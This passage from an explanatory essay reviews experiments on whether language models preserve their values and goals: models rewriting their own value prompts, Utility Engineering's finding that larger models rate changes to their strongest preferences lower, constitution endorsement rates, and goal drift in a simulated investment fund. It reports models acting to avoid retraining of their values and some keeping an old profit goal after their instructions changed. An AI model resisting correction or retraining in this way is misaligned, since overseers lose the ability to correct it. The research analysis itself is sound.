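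These runs can't show whether a model would keep its original value statement, because no model started with one. Each model rewrote its prompt, but its weights stayed the same. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without a self-written prompt, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. If training had already given GPT-4o its regard for accuracy, we should expect that value to keep appearing across a hundred rewrites of the prompt.

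Stroganov also tested whether a model's earlier version would approve of the later one. For a sample of changes that models had adopted as improvements, the model answered the same question with the old prompt and with the new one. The model with the old prompt then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

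Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new version's answer in seven of ten comparisons and the old version's in one. GPT-5.1 preferred the new version's answer in only three of 18 comparisons and the old version's in eight. GPT-4o made no consistent choice in any of its 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 had therefore adopted several changes that its earlier version judged as changes for the worse.

A realistic agent in the 2016 model would never do this, because it foresees the effects of every change. GPT-5.1 seems to have tested its changes badly. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, none of the models considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. This behavior is closer to that of the imperfect agents of Tětek and colleagues than to that of an agent that has changed its mind about what matters. The judge also compared the quality of answers, which might not reveal a difference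 in values.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lets the model compare a character's current values with its original ones. Twenty-five characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, compete for water on a grid. Each has a fixed profile that lists its values and moral boundaries, and an editable copy of that profile. Once a character has gathered enough important memories, the model sees both profiles and decides whether to revise the copy.

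In one experiment, Ng and colleagues ran all the characters three times, varying how much memory a character needed before it could revise its values. Only eight of the 75 resulting histories included a revision. But the runs lasted 40 steps, and many characters died or never had an opportunity to revise, so the low count isn't good evidence that characters were attached to their original values.

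In a longer pilot study, characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. A ruthless character called Drusa resolved not to use spiritual language "to mask the will to power". Ng and colleagues caution that such additions could be explained by the model's training to be helpful and harmless, or by a prompt that invites it to compare two versions of itself. They also measured what the characters wrote about themselves, which may not match how the characters acted.

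Restoring an agent's original self-description may not restore its original behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment with an agent whose self-description emphasised careful, bounded reasoning. The experimenter replaced this description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the first description. The agent kept those memories and still answered more decisively than it had at the start. To get its old values back, an agent like this would have to find everything that now influenced its behaviour, including its memories.

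### How models rate changes to their values

Researchers can also ask models how they would feel about having different values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

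P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues studied changes in values by taking pairs of outcomes where a model preferred one to the other and describing a future in which that preference had reversed. They treated a reversal as more severe when the model's current utilities for the two outcomes were further apart. They then measured the correlation between the severity of a reversal and the utility the model gave to that future. A low correlation means that the model especially disliked reversals of its strongest preferences. The correlation fell as models became larger, so larger models were less willing to accept major changes to their values.

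Goal preservation predicts this pattern, but there is another possible explanation. A model that strongly prefers the end of a famine to its spread might give a low rating to a future in which it prefers the spread because an AI that likes famines sounds bad, whether or not the AI is itself. The descriptions also leave out what the changed model would do, although the preservation argument depends entirely on that. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

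Claude's constitution is a document describing the values Anthropic wants its models to have. According to the online summary *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company had four models read the document and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed it. Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently endorsed the document, after discussing tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%.

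Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so these endorsements are weak evidence that the constitution's values are good. A model trained on a different constitution might endorse that one just as readily, as an agent with cake function B would decide to keep B. Haiku's low figure shows that a model trained on a document won't always endorse it when asked. The models were also asked about only one set of values, and their answers had no effect on which values they would have afterwards.

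Researchers have found that some models act to avoid having their values retrained, and later work found that this varies considerably between models.

### Losing a goal without deciding to give it up

Researchers use the term *goal drift* for behaviour that departs from the goal in an agent's instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages during the simulation pressed it to reduce emissions instead. At each step, drift was

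0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If the agent has invested everything, drift is the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. For example, drift is 0.3 if 70% is in profitable stocks and 30% is in green ones.

Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero drift, apart from small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had the other models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its assigned goal. Several continued in the same direction. In a related test, the researchers instructed models to reduce emissions for a while and then return to pursuing profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the green stocks the fund already held.

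An agent that names the right goal but neglects to sell old stocks has not concluded that another goal is better. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure that are consistent with this behavior and could occur without the agent comparing two goals. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from the information the agent has later on. In *binding drift*, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of what it refers to.

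In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, some models seemed to hold on to a goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to lowering emissions, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before it acts.

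Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that kept pursuing their old goal had noticed the new instructions. If those models were protecting the goal because they foresaw the consequences of losing it, one might expect more reasoning to make them hold on to it more strongly, but the reasoning version of Claude gave up the profit goal more readily. It may have had a more basic aim of following its current instructions, in which case it kept that aim when it switched goals.

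The values a model learns in training can also conflict with the goal in its prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) lists three major influences on goal drift in coding agents: value alignment, adversarial pressure and accumulated context. When such an agent breaks an instruction, the goal it abandons may never have been its own.

### What a direct test would need

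In the theory, an agent's utility function ranks everything it could do. A value statement in a prompt influences a language model's behavior along with the task, the conversation and the model's training. When the model rewrites the statement, it judges which draft is better using what it learned in training, which the rewrite doesn't change. Surveys that ask a model which values it prefers are even further from the theory, because the model doesn't get the values it picks.

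To test this directly, experimenters would first need to know what the agent valued. They would have to check its choices in many new situations, because an agent trained on a chosen reward function might learn different values, as the coin-collecting agent did. They could then offer it several functions, including its own, and build a successor that actually used the one it picked. They should also ask the agent to predict what a successor with each function would do, so that they could tell whether a surprising choice came from a poor forecast or from an unexpected standard for judging the functions.

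Suppose the paperclip agent passed these checks and could keep A, adopt B or adopt the constant function. As before, keeping A leads to 90 clips, and adopting the constant function leads to none. In one version of the test, a successor with B makes only 5 clips alongside its cakes. In the other, the experimenters promise extra wire to a successor with B, so it makes 95 clips.

| How the agent scores its options | If B leads to 5 clips | If B leads to 95 clips |
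|---|---|---|
| By A throughout | Keep A | Adopt B |
| By the successor's own function | Adopt the constant | Adopt the constant |
| By A, but only while it still has A | Keep A | Keep A |

An agent that merely disliked change would keep A in both versions, so the second version is needed to show whether an agent that keeps A in the first is scoring its options by A. A matching agent trained on B should make the corresponding choices about cakes. If both agents chose A, they would probably be relying on a value they shared. Repeating the offer after each agent had learned more about the world would test whether its judgement lasted.

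If programmers write an agent that scores every option by A and forecasts correctly, its choice follows from its design and the test adds nothing to the theorem. A trained agent could surprise us, but its training might already have determined its choice. If it had practised choosing among functions and had still been rewarded for clips after every switch, it would have learned to protect A. If its rewards had instead come from whichever function it chose, it would have learned to pick the constant. The experimenters would therefore have to withhold the option of changing functions until the test.
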